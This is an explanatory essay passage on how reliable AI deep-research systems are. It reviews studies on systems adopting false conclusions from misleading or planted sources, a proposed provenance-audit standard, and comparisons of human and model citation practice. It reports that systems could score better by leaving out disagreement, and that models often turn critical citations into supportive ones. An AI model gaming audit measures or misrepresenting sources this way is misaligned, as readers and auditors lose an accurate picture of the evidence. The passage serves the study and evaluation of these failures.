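Independent checking helps only if it finds better evidence. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, one of the open-source systems adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Instructing the system to verify important claims lowered this to 37% to 57%, and a separate check of the finished report lowered it to 20% to 58%. Using both worked best for two of the models, but the third still adopted the false conclusion in 62% of reports, more than with either method alone,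 possibly because the final check found the misleading documents again.

Weak sources can mislead even when nobody planted them. One of the three tools that wrote about the Spanish plume repeated an error found in several of the articles, which describe the plume as warm, moist air. Under the original definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

### A proposed standard for audits

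Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard that would expose some of these failures. It requires a system to record how each claim follows from its sources, including which sources contradict each other. Auditors would then calculate four measures:

- *Provenance coverage*: claims with a complete recorded path back to sources / all claims.
- *Provenance soundness*: citations whose source entails the claim strongly enough / all citations.
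- *Contradiction transparency*: conflicts between sources that the report discloses / all conflicts between its sources.
- *Audit effort*: the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

The first two resemble existing citation measures, but the third is designed to measure lost disagreement. In the shipwreck example, each of the three positive studies conflicts with each of the two others, which makes six conflicting pairs. The misleading sentence discloses none of them, and the fair one discloses all six.

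This works only if the auditor knows about the conflicts. If the system never found studies 4 and 5, there are no conflicting pairs and the measure is 0 divided by 0. It also can't detect a planted document that nothing else in the collection contradicts.

Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the sources and reasoning steps behind a claim. By that count, the fair sentence with five sources would look harder to audit than the misleading one with three. Systems could therefore score better by leaving out disagreement, unless evaluators also consider contradiction transparency.

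They argue that better models won't make such records unnecessary, as they expect some developers to claim, because readers need to know which source supports which claim even when everything in the report is correct. They also argue that finding errors later takes more effort, in response to the objection that checking is slow.

Nobody appears to have tested the standard as a whole. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate it with one constructed example, in which a system with full records scores 100% on the first three measures. They don't apply it to real reports or measure anyone's audit time. The closest evidence on effort is the earlier finding that people check text faster when citations point to short spans.

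*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests the related idea that better records help auditors find errors. Automated auditors looked for incorrect claims in the work of several AI research systems. They were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's structured records than with those of two other systems. This supports keeping such records, but it doesn't show how much time they would save a person.

### Do human authors do the same?

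Human authors also choose their sources and simplify what they find, so a machine-written report shouldn't have to meet a standard that no human-written review meets. But the available comparisons suggest that models simplify more. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee of about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. These summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain overly broad generalizations. Those models are now old, and summarizing one text is easier than combining many.

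Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared how people and models use citations. They removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models choose papers to cite and write replacements. In the original papers, 19% of the citations presented the cited work as a rival approach, a contradictory finding or something to improve on. In the models' versions, only 10.7% to 17.2% did. The models turned 12.5% to 31.1% of the original critical citations into supportive ones, and made the opposite change much less often.

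The models saw only the sentences immediately before and after the gap and a few details about the paper, so they often couldn't have known that the author disagreed with the cited work. The human authors were also biased, in that they often cited people close to them in the coauthor network, especially for support. The models cited more distant authors but favored papers that were already popular.

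None of these studies compares complete human and machine reviews of the same sources to see how much of the sources' disagreement each leaves out. The Spanish plume study comes closest, since it had a published human review of the same articles. But it used that review as the standard for judging the tools, and one of the two experts who scored the tools' texts was the review's lead author. A fairer test would have independent experts score both kinds of review without knowing which were machine-written.
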